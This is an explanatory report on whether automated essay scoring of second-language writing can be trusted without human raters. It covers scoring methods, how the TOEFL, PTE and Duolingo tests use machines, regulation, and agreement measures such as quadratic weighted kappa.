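# Can automated essay scoring of second-language writing be trusted without a teacher?

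## What is automated essay scoring, and what would it mean for it to act alone?

Automated essay scoring (AES) uses software to give a text a score meant to match a trained human rater's. The idea dates from the 1960s, and its main attraction is that it can handle large numbers of essays. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, put the number of essays written for the GRE, an American admissions test, at more than 1.3 million in 2012. Zhang worked at ETS, which runs the GRE and the TOEFL test of English and has scored essays by machine since 1999.

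Many of the essays that machines now score are written in a second language (L2), meaning any language other than the writer's first (L1). The score can determine a writer's class placement, university offer or visa. Testers often report it on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a six-level scale of language ability from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 recent studies, of which 31 dealt with L2 writers, 22 dealt with L1 writers, and 12 did not make this clear.

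### How people mark learners' essays

A human rater works from a rubric, which describes what each score level requires. On a five-point scale, a 4 might require a clear position, reasonable support and errors that rarely get in the reader's way, while a 2 might cover an essay with a thin argument and errors that often hide the meaning. Raters give the whole essay one mark in holistic scoring and a separate mark for each quality in analytic scoring. *Exploring zero-shot essay scoring* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection with both kinds of score, ELLIPSE, which contains about 6,500 essays by English learners in American schools. Each essay has an overall score and separate scores for cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions.

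Large testing programmes recruit raters, teach them the rubric, certify them, then monitor them and retrain those who score inaccurately. Raters err in well-known ways. Some are consistently harsher than others, some gradually change their standards over weeks, and some let one striking quality of an essay influence their judgement of the rest. Zhang says these weaknesses are why tests for admission or professional licences usually assign more than one rater to each essay.

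*TOEFL11* (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, 2013), which presents 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007 for research, describes the test's double-marking rules in those years. Two raters each gave an essay a score from 1 to 5. If the scores were no more than a point apart, the final mark was their average, so a 4 and a 5 made 4.5. If they were further apart, a third rater read the essay. Scores of 3 and 5 followed by a 4 were averaged to 4. When scores of 2 and 4 were followed by a 5, the 2 was dropped as an outlier and the essay got 4.5. In the rare case of 1, 3 and 5, a fourth score decided the mark.

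If the test had averaged only the first two ratings, 2 and 4, the essay would have scored 3. It scored 4.5 because a third rater happened to like it and gave it a 5. The "human score" that machines are built to match comes from a procedure like this one, so it depends partly on luck.

Most learners don't get that much protection. In a classroom, one teacher marks the essay once, and *Fairness, justice, and criticality* (Plakans and Lee, 2025) notes that classroom assessments generally don't go through the quality checks that large tests have to pass.

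### Three generations of machine scoring

The oldest systems count features of the text. Ellis Page and his colleagues at the University of Connecticut began Project Essay Grade in December 1964 and had results to publish by 1966. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes the method. At least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by American school students. The team then guessed which countable features might correlate with those judgements and wrote programs to count them. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, the computer produced 30 measurements for each essay, and the team used a statistical procedure called multiple regression to calculate how much weight to give each measurement.

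The measurements included counts of commas, prepositions and spelling errors, and average word length. Page treated them as stand-ins for the qualities a teacher cares about, such as apt word choice. He called the qualities "trins" (for intrinsic) and the stand-ins "proxes" (for approximations). The share of uncommon words, for instance, is a prox for apt word choice.

In this invented example, a system uses three features to score essays on a five-point scale. Regression on a few hundred human-scored essays has produced the weights below. A learner hands in a 300-word essay with 18 errors, or 6 per 100 words, and 10 uncommon words per 100.

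| Feature | This essay | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | – | 1.0 |
| Length in words | 300 | 0.006 | +1.8 |
| Errors per 100 words | 6 | −0.15 | −0.9 |
| Uncommon words per 100 words | 10 | 0.08 | +0.8 |
| Predicted score | | | 2.7 |

The essay's score, rounded to the nearest half point, is 2.5. If human raters had given it a 3, the formula's unrounded score would be off by 0.3. Regression chooses the weights that minimize the sum of these gaps, squared, over all the training essays. The formula then applies the same weights to every new essay.

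If the learner writes 100 more words with the same error rate and vocabulary, the prediction rises by 0.6 to 3.3, which rounds to 3.5, a full point higher than before. The increase is the same whether the new words add an argument or repeat the old one, because the formula doesn't measure that.

Real systems of this type are built more carefully. ETS's scoring engine, e-rater, is the best documented. Attali and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (2006) describes a version with ten features. Four were error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics and style, each counted per word so that long essays were not penalised for their length. To find grammar errors, the program looked for pairs of neighbouring words that appear far less often in edited English than one would expect. An organisation feature compared the essay with a five-paragraph template of introduction, three supported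 main points and conclusion, and a fourth main point earned no extra credit. Only two features concerned the topic. They compared the essay's words with those in other essays on the same question, and on average they carried 15 per cent of the weight. The program took a weighted average of all ten features and rescaled it so that its marks had the same mean and spread as those of one human rater. ETS's *How does the e-rater engine compare to human raters?* says that the engine "doesn't have the ability to read".

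Neural models, the next generation, do not use a list of features. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Developers first give such a model general training on a large amount of text. The model splits an essay into word pieces and turns each piece into a string of numbers that depends on the words around it. A final layer computes a score from these numbers. Developers then train the model on essays that people have already scored. For each essay, the training program measures the gap between the model's score and the human one, then slightly adjusts the model's millions of internal weights to narrow it. After many rounds, the model's scores come close to the human scores.

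Neural models need a lot of training data, and their marks are harder to explain. The best-trained comparison models in Choi and colleagues' study learned from roughly 10,000 scored essays. Long essays can also be a problem, because the original BERT accepts only 512 word pieces at a time and the longest essay in the TOEFL collection has 876 words. Anyone at ETS can look up what share of an e-rater mark came from grammar, but nobody can read that directly from a neural model's millions of weights.

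The third generation consists of large language models (LLMs), general text models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The simpler of the two ways to get a score from an LLM is to prompt it with the rubric, the essay question and the learner's text, and ask for a mark. This requires no scored essays, and any teacher with a chatbot can do it. Choi and colleagues refined the procedure by averaging the model's two most likely scores, weighted by their probabilities, so that a 60 per cent probability of a 3 and a 40 per cent probability of a 4 yield 3.4. They also tried showing the model two essays at a time, asking which was better, and using each essay's win rate as its score.

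The other way is fine-tuning, which means extra training on scored essays. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, fine-tuned Gemma 3, an LLM whose weights Google has published, on 480 TOEFL essays that answered two questions. Each training example paired the full rubric, the essay question and the essay with a human score, such as 3.5, but no comments or reasons, so the model wasn't trained to justify its scores. Fine-tuning tends to improve scoring. Gayed reports that in an earlier comparison on the same 480 essays, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 outperformed the more capable GPT-4 working from instructions alone, though both models are now several generations old.

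Newer methods have not entirely replaced older ones. Choi and colleagues also built a scorer that uses only essay length, vocabulary range, and how much a grammar-correction program changed the text. It was not trained on human-scored essays, but it outperformed feature-based systems that were.

When deciding whether to trust automated scoring, it is more useful to group systems by where their standard comes from. Feature-based systems, neural models and fine-tuned LLMs usually learn it from human marks. Zhang warns that if the raters were too harsh on some group of writers, the machine will tend to be too harsh on them as well. A prompted LLM takes its standard from the wording of the rubric and from its general training rather than from a particular team of raters, and the influence of that training is harder to trace.

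### What is different about second-language writing

An essay test for native (L1) speakers mostly measures how writers use a language they already know. L1 writers differ in vocabulary and skill, but di Gennaro (2006) observes in *Second Language Writing Ability* that they have already acquired the grammar they need to form correct sentences. Second-language (L2) writers are often still acquiring it, and getting the form right takes them as much effort as deciding what to say. So the score on an L2 test is supposed to measure language ability as well.

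Errors are expected in second-language writing, and an error count is a weak measure of an essay's quality. Even a good essay at B1, the third CEFR level, will contain plenty. A human rater with a rubric considers whether an error blocks the meaning. An error rate counts "She go to work by bus", which is wrong but clear, the same as a misplaced negative, which can reverse the writer's point.

An essay's content can also be better or worse than its language. Suppose two learners write about public transport. One argues well about who pays for empty rural buses but makes a mistake in every other line. The other has memorised smooth, correct sentences that would fit almost any topic. An analytic rubric might give the first a 4 for content and a 2 for grammar, and the second the reverse. A holistic rater might give both a 3. If the essays were equally long, the three-feature formula above would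 score the second learner clearly higher, because it has a term for errors but none for argument.

Real systems don't necessarily have the same bias as that toy formula. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2018 finding by Ramineni and Williamson that e-rater is, if anything, less severe on language errors than human raters are. It seems to overvalue organisation and development and, at times, undervalue content. Rewarding organisation is risky with L2 writers because many of them, as di Gennaro points out, learned to organise texts differently in their first language. A learner taught to hold back the main point until the end could lose marks for departing from a five-paragraph template, even if her English had no errors.

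### Reliability, validity and stakes

Reliability is how consistently the same writing gets the same score from different raters, on different days or in different runs. Validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of writing ability and using it for a given decision. A program that only counts words is reliable but not valid. It gives the same essay the same score every time, which no human rater can match. Attali and Burstein also describe it as a common finding that scoring by length alone agrees with human marks almost as closely as human raters agree with each other. But a word count doesn't measure writing ability, and a learner who knew how the program worked could raise her mark by copying out her first paragraph again. Agreement with human raters, which most studies of automated essay scoring rely on, is therefore weaker evidence of validity than it may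 seem.

E-rater always gives the same essay the same score, but its scores for a student can vary from one essay to another. Attali and Burstein compared scores for almost 2,000 American school students who had each written two essays on different questions. The reliability of e-rater's scores across the two essays was 0.59, where 1 would mean that both essays put the students in the same order. For the average of two human raters, it was 0.58. People write better on some days and topics than on others, so a single essay is a small sample of their ability, whether a program or a person marks it.

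Plakans and Lee quote the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who holds that validity belongs to the interpretations and uses of scores, not to the test itself. The same mark of 3 may be good enough for choosing next week's grammar exercise but not nearly good enough for refusing someone a place on a degree course.

Those two uses differ in their stakes, meaning how much a learner gains or loses by the decision based on the score. Admission, graduation and citizenship decisions are high-stakes, while a practice test is low-stakes. The effect of a scoring error also depends on the cut score, the score at which the decision changes. If a university requires a 4, a score half a point too low shuts out a learner whose essay deserves exactly 4, but makes no difference to one whose essay deserves a 2. Classroom marks usually count as low-stakes, but a few low ones can keep a pupil in a lower set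 for a year.

### Five degrees of autonomy

Zhang describes four ways a testing programme can use a machine's score: as the only score, as feedback, as a contribution to the final mark, or as a check on a human rater. Teachers using chatbots have since added another use, as a draft mark. When a machine scores by itself, it also matters a good deal whether anyone checks it. These distinctions give five degrees of acting alone, each illustrated with an invented example.

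1. Practice feedback only. A learner preparing for an exam pastes an essay into a website, gets a 3 and some comments on her verb endings, and writes another. Nobody else ever sees the 3.
2. A draft score for the teacher. A teacher with 90 essays has a system propose a mark for each. He reads them, changes 14 of the marks and enters the grades himself.
3. One of two raters. In a national exam, one examiner and one machine score every essay. If they differ by more than a point, a second examiner reads it.
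4. Sole scorer with some essays checked by people. A university scores 4,000 placement essays by machine. Staff re-mark 200 of them, chosen at random.
5. Sole scorer with no check. A company sells an online English certificate. Applicants write for twenty minutes, the machine scores the text, and the certificate arrives by email before anyone has read a word.

The machine acts alone in the last two cases. The placement test counts even though people re-mark 200 of the 4,000 essays, because the other 3,800 students get a mark that no person has checked. By re-marking a sample, the university can find out that its system scores everyone half a point too low, or that it is unfair to speakers of one language, but it can't find out which students outside the sample got the wrong mark.

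The line between assisting a human rater and acting alone is less clear in practice. When the machine is one of two raters, a programme may average the two scores, or it may report only the human score and use the machine's to decide whether the essay needs another reader. Even in the second, more cautious-sounding method, the machine controls which essays are read again. If the teacher with 90 essays approves all the draft marks without opening the essays, the system has acted alone, even if the school's policy describes it differently.

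How much autonomy is acceptable depends on the stakes. In 2013, Zhang judged that using a machine as the only scorer was defensible for low-stakes assessments, but that the technology was not mature enough for high-stakes decisions. Zhang was assessing programs that counted errors and matched vocabulary, years before people could give an LLM an essay and a rubric.

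## Where do machines already score learners' writing, and what do the rules allow?

The TOEFL iBT, PTE Academic and the Duolingo English Test, which universities around the world accept, now use machines to do most or all of the scoring of writing. In August 2025 Pearson, which owns PTE Academic, gave human markers a share of the writing in a test it had scored mainly by machine. In January 2026 ETS launched a new TOEFL and stopped promising that a person would score every response.

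### The TOEFL since January 2026

Under the old rule, the TOEFL's machine was one of two raters. ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024) states that "every response is evaluated by both the AI and a human". If the two disagreed, a second person reviewed the response.

The new test began on 21 January 2026. In its writing section, test takers build ten sentences, which the computer marks right or wrong, then write an email and a post for an academic discussion. The email and the post are each worth up to 5 points, so half of the section's 20 raw points depend on a judgement of free writing.

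ETS describes who scores TOEFL responses differently to different audiences. For teachers, *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025) says that responses "will be scored by the ETS proprietary AI scoring engine", while human ratings train the engine and "provide oversight". *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, 2025) says less bluntly that ETS uses its engines "as well as human scoring". *Understanding TOEFL Scores*, a public web page for test takers, mentions a "centralized scoring team" but not AI.

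The manual is most informative in its pages on training raters, where Manna explains that human raters "step in to provide scores" when the engine "lacks confidence or encounters difficulty", and that certified raters regularly review a random sample of responses. But Manna also writes there that "Responses from each test taker are scored by more than one rater." That would mean people score every response if "rater" meant a person and "responses" meant all of them. It could also mean only that a test taker's 13 written and spoken answers don't all go to the same rater, or ETS may be counting the engine as a rater.

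Gün Alayafı, Ertuğan and Demirdirek attended an ETS event in November 2025. In *2026 TOEFL iBT*, an article for Sabancı University in Turkey, they report that ETS representatives said not every response would necessarily get a human review. They add that ETS does not disclose what proportion does. The blog TOEFL Resources spotted an earlier ETS paper in which AI "manages most of the scoring" and people review a sample, but the blogger then heard from "reliable sources" that the process had not changed at that point.

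A machine is probably now the only scorer of most TOEFL emails and discussion posts, and people mark a sample plus the doubtful cases. Texas uses a similar design in its state school tests. An engine of this kind can estimate how likely each of its scores is to match a human one, and a person marks any response whose estimate falls below a level the programme sets. If, to use invented figures, the engine sent one response in ten to a person and raters sampled one in fifty of the rest, about 88 per cent of responses would have no human reader.

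The most detailed criticism comes from *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS* (Ren and Blackhurst, 2026), written for IELTS, a rival test that universities use for the same purpose. Ren and Blackhurst compare the TOEFL's rubric with the features that ETS lists for its scoring engine. The rubric for the email requires elaboration that serves the writer's purpose, while the features listed for elaboration are the number of sentences, the coherence of the text and its similarity to the question. They argue that a test taker could raise all three with a longer, loosely related email full of stock linking phrases.

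One weakness in the argument is that ETS presents its list as examples, so the engine may well use other features. Ren and Blackhurst also credit ETS for publishing the features at all. But they are right that the amount of human involvement now matters more. Under the old rule, a rater who saw a padded email could disagree with the engine and trigger another review. Under the new rule, if the engine scores that email with high confidence, no human reviews it unless it is in the sample.

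Australia is an exception. According to ETS's *2026-2027 TOEFL iBT Information Bulletin*, Australian visas require either a test taken before 21 January 2026 or a separate version called TOEFL iBT Australia. Stabler-Havener, in *TOEFL iBT Enhancements Australia and New Zealand Institutions*, tells universities in both countries that their test keeps its old format and scoring methodology. If that includes the 2024 rule, a human still rates every response from an applicant to Sydney, but perhaps not from an applicant to Toronto. ETS doesn't say that Australia objected to the scoring, and the exception may instead be due to the new test's different format or score scale.

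ETS says it uses AI for accuracy, consistency, scale and speed. In its bulletin, ETS promises ordinary TOEFL scores in about three days and Australian ones in four to eight, so the new arrangement may save some time. But Pearson returns most results within two days, even though people now help to mark the essays.

### Why Pearson added human markers

Pearson has used automated scoring in PTE Academic since the test's launch in 2009, and test takers have learned to work around it. Hughes and Clesham (2024), in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, describe a trade in essay templates, which are memorised paragraphs with gaps for the topic. The same templates circulate for other tests that include an essay. A well-filled template can look relevant to almost any question, and human raters miss templates too.

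Pearson first tried to deal with memorised text by machine. In 2022 it introduced a program that compares each essay with a store of known templates and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how heavily the essay relies on memorised text. Essays above a set threshold scored zero, with no person involved.

Human disagreement limited how far Pearson could automate this check. Hughes and Clesham report a trial in which two raters independently judged whether each of 2,000 essays was "gamed", meaning that the writer had relied on templates so heavily that the essay misrepresented her ability. The raters agreed on only 1,530 of them. A program trained on such judgements has no firm standard to learn in doubtful cases, so Pearson set the threshold high and decided to pass more cases to people. Hughes and Clesham explain that "there are some decisions we are more comfortable with humans making". They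 also argue for keeping the machine, because no individual rater can keep up with every template in circulation.

Pearson announced human markers for two speaking tasks in 2024. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, AI still scores every response, but a person also marks the content in seven of the 22 question types, including the essay and two kinds of written summary. If the person and the machine differ, a second person decides. The change applies to tests taken after 7 August 2025, according to Pearson's *Updates to PTE Academic*.

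The machine is therefore one of two raters for an essay's content and the only rater for its language, so no person can correct an overly harsh grammar mark before the first result. However, a response that scores zero for content gets no other points, according to Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*.

A hypothetical candidate fills a template with the word "tourism" eleven times. The machine gives her some credit for content, but a human marker recognises the template and gives zero, and a second marker agrees. She then also loses her points for grammar and vocabulary, on a task that makes up 31 per cent of the Writing score on average.

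It is unclear how independent the human marker is. In the 2024 plan for speaking tasks, raters saw a label from the detection program, such as "Some evidence of gaming", before they decided, so their judgments were not independent of the program. Pearson now tells test takers that the marker "will only see your response", but it says this to reassure them about names and photographs, so the statement may not rule out the labels.

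Pearson still calls the test "primarily AI-scored", and it did not extend the change to PTE Core, which Canada accepts for immigration. In a press release about the new design, Pearson says the human experts are there to detect copied or unoriginal work. It does not say they are there to correct inaccurate marking. Pearson says in *How do you know PTE Academic’s computer marking works?* that it lets the computer mark once the computer's scores correlate highly with human ones.

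### Duolingo and the case for no human marker

Duolingo, the language-learning company, goes furthest in using machines to score writing. Its *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* states that "All answers on the DET [Duolingo English Test] are scored by AI". In the test's short writing tasks, test takers describe photographs for a minute each, summarise a conversation, answer two linked questions in eight minutes and write a five-minute sample. A program trained on thousands of human-scored answers judges the content, coherence, grammar and vocabulary.

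Duolingo says that human proctors review every test to protect its integrity, and that they also review responses a program has flagged as off topic or gibberish. The proctors check whether the right person took the test honestly, not whether an essay deserved 110 or 120 on the test's scale of 10 to 160. Universities may set their minimum score at a point like these.

Of the five degrees, this is very close to a sole scorer with no check. It has one safeguard that my invented certificate company lacked, because universities receive the writing sample along with the score. An admissions officer who doubts a 115 can read what the applicant wrote. But she isn't required to, and if she has 3,000 applications to check against a minimum score, she has little reason to.

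Duolingo states its reasons most openly of the three. The test runs around the clock and costs less than older ones, and the Duolingo guide adds that a program avoids the fatigue and inconsistency of human raters, so scores don't depend on luck or examiner bias. The guide is right about fatigue but only half right about bias. A program that learns from human scores removes individual examiners' quirks, but it can still pick up any prejudice the examiners shared, as Zhang warned.

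### Tests that keep examiners

IELTS has traditionally relied on trained examiners to score its essays, and its speaking test is still an interview with an examiner. A candidate who disputes a result can pay for a re-mark by another examiner and gets the fee back if the score changes. Because no machine score is involved, IELTS falls below the lowest of the five degrees. Its owners therefore have a commercial reason to point out the weaknesses of machine scoring in other tests.

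Linguaskill, which Cambridge sells to universities and employers for quick placement, has used a program to mark writing, with examiners marking the responses that the program scores with low confidence. The TOEFL also combines machine and human scoring, though the stakes are usually lower in a placement test.

### Disputing a machine's score

TOEFL and PTE Academic both let test takers challenge a writing score, which a person then reviews. TOEFL candidates can pay ETS for a review by "scoring specialists" within 30 days of the test. The new score replaces the old one, even if it is lower.

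ETS refuses a review to anyone who has already asked it to send scores to an institution. The test fee includes up to four free score reports, but candidates must choose who gets them before they know their results. Read literally, these rules mean that a candidate who uses the free reports gives up the right to a review. To keep that right, a candidate has to wait for the score and then pay for each report.

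Pearson's rescoring procedure is more thorough. Two people independently mark every extended response, in speaking as well as writing, and a third settles any disagreement. The rescore does not use machine scores. Pearson allows one rescore per test, gives no reasons for the outcome, and does not rescore multiple-choice or similar questions.

This replaces one method of scoring with another, rather than only checking the first score for mistakes. Even the candidate's pronunciation, which Pearson otherwise leaves to the machine so that nobody judges her accent, gets a human mark. Pearson acknowledges that small differences between human raters can add up to a noticeable change, but maintains that such a change doesn't mean the original score was wrong. That may be true, but if human marking can lift a score that was one point short past a university's minimum, whether the candidate gets in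 may depend on whether she could afford to ask for it.

### Practice tests and classrooms

Some of the same technology is also used where the stakes are much lower. Pearson sells practice tests that use the official PTE scoring engine, so a learner can see roughly where she stands before she books the real test. Nobody can override the score, but nobody needs to, because it affects nothing except perhaps when she books. Pearson warns teachers that the result is unreliable if the learner answers only some of the questions.

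In ordinary classrooms, the teacher is supposed to be the safeguard. England's Department for Education told teachers in June 2025 that they could use AI for low-stakes marking, such as quizzes and homework, as long as they checked the results. This is the second of the five degrees, a draft score for the teacher. The department has no practical way to find out whether teachers actually check.

### What the law and regulators allow

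None of these arrangements is illegal in the European Union. The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate learning outcomes or decide who gets into an educational institution. This includes essay-marking software for schools and, very probably, tests that universities use for admission. Companies that supply such systems will have to manage their risks, document how they work and design them so that people can oversee them.

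The Act's duty of human oversight does not require a person to read each essay. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. A test that sends doubtful responses to raters and has them check a sample of the rest could probably comply, though it would find it harder if nobody had the power to change a score.

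The Act's oversight duty isn't in force yet. It was due to apply to educational systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed it to 2 December 2027. Even then, most systems already on the market will stay outside the rules until their makers change the design significantly. That could include an essay scorer launched in December 2026.

The law is harder to apply to classroom tools. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, and a company that sells draft marks to teachers might claim the exemption. I doubt the claim should succeed, because the exemption is meant for systems that don't materially influence the decision, and a teacher who sees a proposed 3 before reading the essay has a strong hint about the grade. The makers of general chatbots don't offer them specifically for grading, so if a school officially adopts one for that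 purpose, the law could treat the school as the provider of a high-risk system and require the paperwork that comes with that role.

England's rules are stricter but cover a narrower field. Ofqual, which regulates GCSEs, A levels and many other qualifications there, said in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work does not comply with its rules, citing the risks of bias and inaccuracy and the difficulty of explaining a mark. An exam board can still use AI alongside a human marker, or to check the quality of human marking. Duolingo's arrangement would therefore break the rules for a GCSE in English. The rule doesn't cover a university's own placement test or the many language certificates outside the regulated system.

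Professional bodies have mostly asked testing programmes for evidence and let them decide whether to rely on machine scores. Three American associations, for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which language testers also use. The 2014 edition requires programmes that score complex responses by computer to document the algorithm's rationale and accuracy. It sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require a human rater.

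## How closely do machine scores match human scores?

On essays by L2 writers, programs trained on human-scored essays can match human raters at least as closely as two raters match each other. Chatbots given only a rubric sometimes come close and sometimes fall far short, and it is still unclear which to expect from the models released in 2026. The measure of agreement matters a great deal, because the same scores can show 100 per cent agreement on one measure and none on another.

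### Exact and adjacent agreement

Gayed ran the fine-tuned Gemma 3 model on all 12,100 essays in the public TOEFL collection, which has 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 first languages. The essays answer eight questions, none of which appeared in the model's training. ETS has published only a score band for each essay: low for scores of 1 to 2, medium for 2.5 to 3.5 and high for 4 to 5. Gayed sorted the model's scores into the same bands and counted the matches.

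| Band from ETS raters | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 766 | 562 | 2 | 1,330 |
| Medium | 268 | 5,579 | 721 | 6,568 |
| High | 0 | 1,134 | 3,068 | 4,202 |
| Total | 1,034 | 7,275 | 3,791 | 12,100 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same score from the raters and the model. Here, the scores match on 766 + 5,579 + 3,068 = 9,413 essays, or 77.8 per cent. Some of this agreement is due to chance. The raters and the model both put more than half of the essays in the medium band, so randomly assigning the model's bands to the essays would still match about 44 per cent of them.

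Adjacent agreement also accepts scores that are one step apart. By this measure, Gayed's model agreed with the human scores on all but 2 of the 12,100 essays, or 99.98 per cent. But the scale has only three bands, so a score counts as wrong only if it rates a low essay high or a high essay low. Assigning the scores at random would reach 94 per cent, and rating every essay medium would reach 100 per cent.

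Adjacent agreement also overstates machines' accuracy on longer scales. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download and run, score 1,000 essays by American school students on a scale of 1 to 6. The models matched the human score exactly on 36 to 49 per cent of the essays and came within a point on 82 to 95 per cent. Human raters had given 849 of the 1,000 essays a 2, 3 or 4, so a program that always answered 3 would have come within a point on 85 per cent of all the essays.

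### Quadratic weighted kappa

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for luck and penalises large misses more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it can fall below 0. The formula divides the disagreement in the real scores by the disagreement that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (sum of w × O) / (sum of w × E)

The sums run over every cell of a table like the one above. O is the number of essays in the cell. E is the number expected there by chance, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the total number of essays. The weight w is (i − j)² / (K − 1)², where i and j are the positions of the human and machine scores on the scale and K is the number of possible scores. With three bands, a matching pair has a weight of 0, a pair one band apart 0.25, and a pair two bands apart 1.

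In Gayed's table, 2,685 essays (562 + 268 + 721 + 1,134) are one band off and 2 are two bands off. With weights of 0.25 for one band and 1 for two, the weighted disagreement is 2,685 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 = 673.25.

Random scoring would produce much more disagreement. For instance, of the 1,330 essays that raters called low, about 417 (1,330 × 3,791 / 12,100) would land in the high band by chance, whereas the model put 2 there. Across the whole table, about 5,945 essays would be one band off by chance and 776 would be two bands off, for a weighted disagreement of about 2,262. Dividing the model's 673.25 by 2,262 gives 0.298, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.702. This is just above 0.70, which *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) gives as the level that testers generally consider acceptable.

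The program that rates every essay medium would have a QWK of 0. It would put 5,532 essays one band off, for a weighted disagreement of 1,383. The disagreement expected by chance is also 1,383, because the program's ratings don't depend on the essays.

QWK can give the same value to models with different faults. Rangel and Davalos point out that a model that marks every essay one point too high and a model that pulls every score towards the middle can reach similar figures, although subtracting a point fixes only the first. QWK also depends on how much the writers' scores vary. Gayed's model put German speakers in the right band 76.5 per cent of the time, close to its overall rate, but its QWK for them was only 0.531. This was partly because almost none of them wrote a low-scoring essay, so more of their scores would match by chance.

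### Correlation

Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only the order in which they rank the essays. Neither shows whether a program marks more harshly or leniently than human raters. A program that gave every essay exactly one point less than the raters did would correlate perfectly with them but would fail some learners they had passed.

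Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses a formula that links the two measures closely. QWK is roughly the correlation multiplied by

2 × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the machine and human scores and d is the gap between their averages. The multiplier is 1 if the averages and spreads are identical and less than 1 otherwise. Say a machine's scores correlate at 0.80 with the raters' and have the same spread, but are half a standard deviation lower on average. The multiplier is 2 / 2.25, or 0.89, and the QWK drops to 0.71. A researcher who reported only the 0.80 would leave out the harshness.

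### Sixty-five studies and no average

Li and colleagues synthesized 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 that compared LLM essay scores with human scores. Of these, 38 reported quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), with values from 0.00 to 0.97, most of them above 0.30. Another 22 reported only correlations, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, with many between 0.50 and 0.80. The remaining five used other measures. GPT-4 was used in 32 studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, compared with five for Claude and three for Gemini, so the synthesis mostly describes OpenAI's older models.

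Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average because the studies used measures that can't be converted into one another, and because an average would have mixed best cases with typical ones. Some studies gave only their best result, others an average, and others a range over dozens of combinations of model and instructions. The spread within a single study could be as wide as the spread between studies. In one 2024 study, QWKs ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the wording of the instructions and the set of essays. Li and colleagues suspect that computer scientists report the best case more often than language teachers do because they are trying to build the best system.

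The highest figures tended to come from public collections such as the TOEFL essays, and lower ones from small sets of classroom work. That is discouraging for teachers, because the classroom sets are much closer to what they mark. The 0.00 came from a study of GPT-4 on one institution's own placement test. Li and colleagues also noticed higher agreement when the instructions included a detailed rubric and example essays, but they did not test this. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues (2023), working at Duolingo, found that GPT-4 could rate short L2 answers almost as well as modern scoring programs when they gave it scored examples. *Comparing GPT-based approaches in automated writing evaluation* (Liu, Lu and Qi, 2025) found no clear benefit from examples on TOEFL essays.

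### Results for second-language essays

Training on human scores helps more reliably than better instructions do. In 2023 Mizumoto and Eguchi had GPT-3 score the same 12,100 TOEFL essays without any special training, and Gayed quotes its agreement with ETS as a QWK of 0.388. GPT-3's scores were not very consistent either, with a QWK of 0.682 between repeated runs. Adding measurements of each essay's language to GPT-3's scores raised agreement with ETS to 0.605, and Gayed's fine-tuned model reached 0.702. Liu, Lu and Qi found that fine-tuned GPT models beat an ordinary GPT-4, which in turn beat GPT-3.5. According to Gayed, two of their fine-tuned models reached 0.81, but the test essays answered the same eight questions as the training essays.

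A scoring model should be tested on questions it was not trained on, and Gayed's model did reasonably well on eight of these. Its QWK ranged only from 0.677 to 0.730, and was no higher on two questions that resembled its training topics. An earlier test of the same set-up produced a QWK of 0.828, but the essays answered the two training questions and were scored in half points instead of bands. The change of scale probably explains some of the drop, because an essay that deserves a 2 and gets a 2.5 now counts as a whole band wrong.

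A prompted chatbot can sometimes match that result without any training. In *Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence*, Aydın, Kışla and colleagues (2025) gave 590 adults learning Turkish 20 minutes to write an email complaining about a tour. One of 20 experienced raters marked each email from 0 to 10, using a rubric with six criteria. GPT-4o then marked the emails using the same rubric, with no example essays. The QWK between its scores and the raters' was 0.72, and the correlation was 0.73. The average score was 6.2 from GPT-4o and 6.1 from the raters.

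GPT-4o and the rater still differed by more than 2.5 points on 89 of the emails, about 15 per cent. That is a large gap on a ten-point scale, and neither the average nor the QWK shows it. GPT-4o was not necessarily wrong on all 89. Aydın and colleagues calculated that about a third of the variation in the gap between machine and human scores was due to which rater had marked the email. Each email had only one rater, so nobody can tell how many of the 89 another person would have marked as GPT-4o did.

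Agreement was weaker on the separate criteria. The correlation between GPT-4o's marks and the raters' marks was 0.65 for completing the task, 0.61 for grammar, 0.52 for vocabulary and 0.44 for format. GPT-4o's vocabulary marks correlated slightly better with the raters' task-completion marks (0.56) than with their vocabulary marks. This suggests that GPT-4o's marks on the separate criteria partly reflected one general impression.

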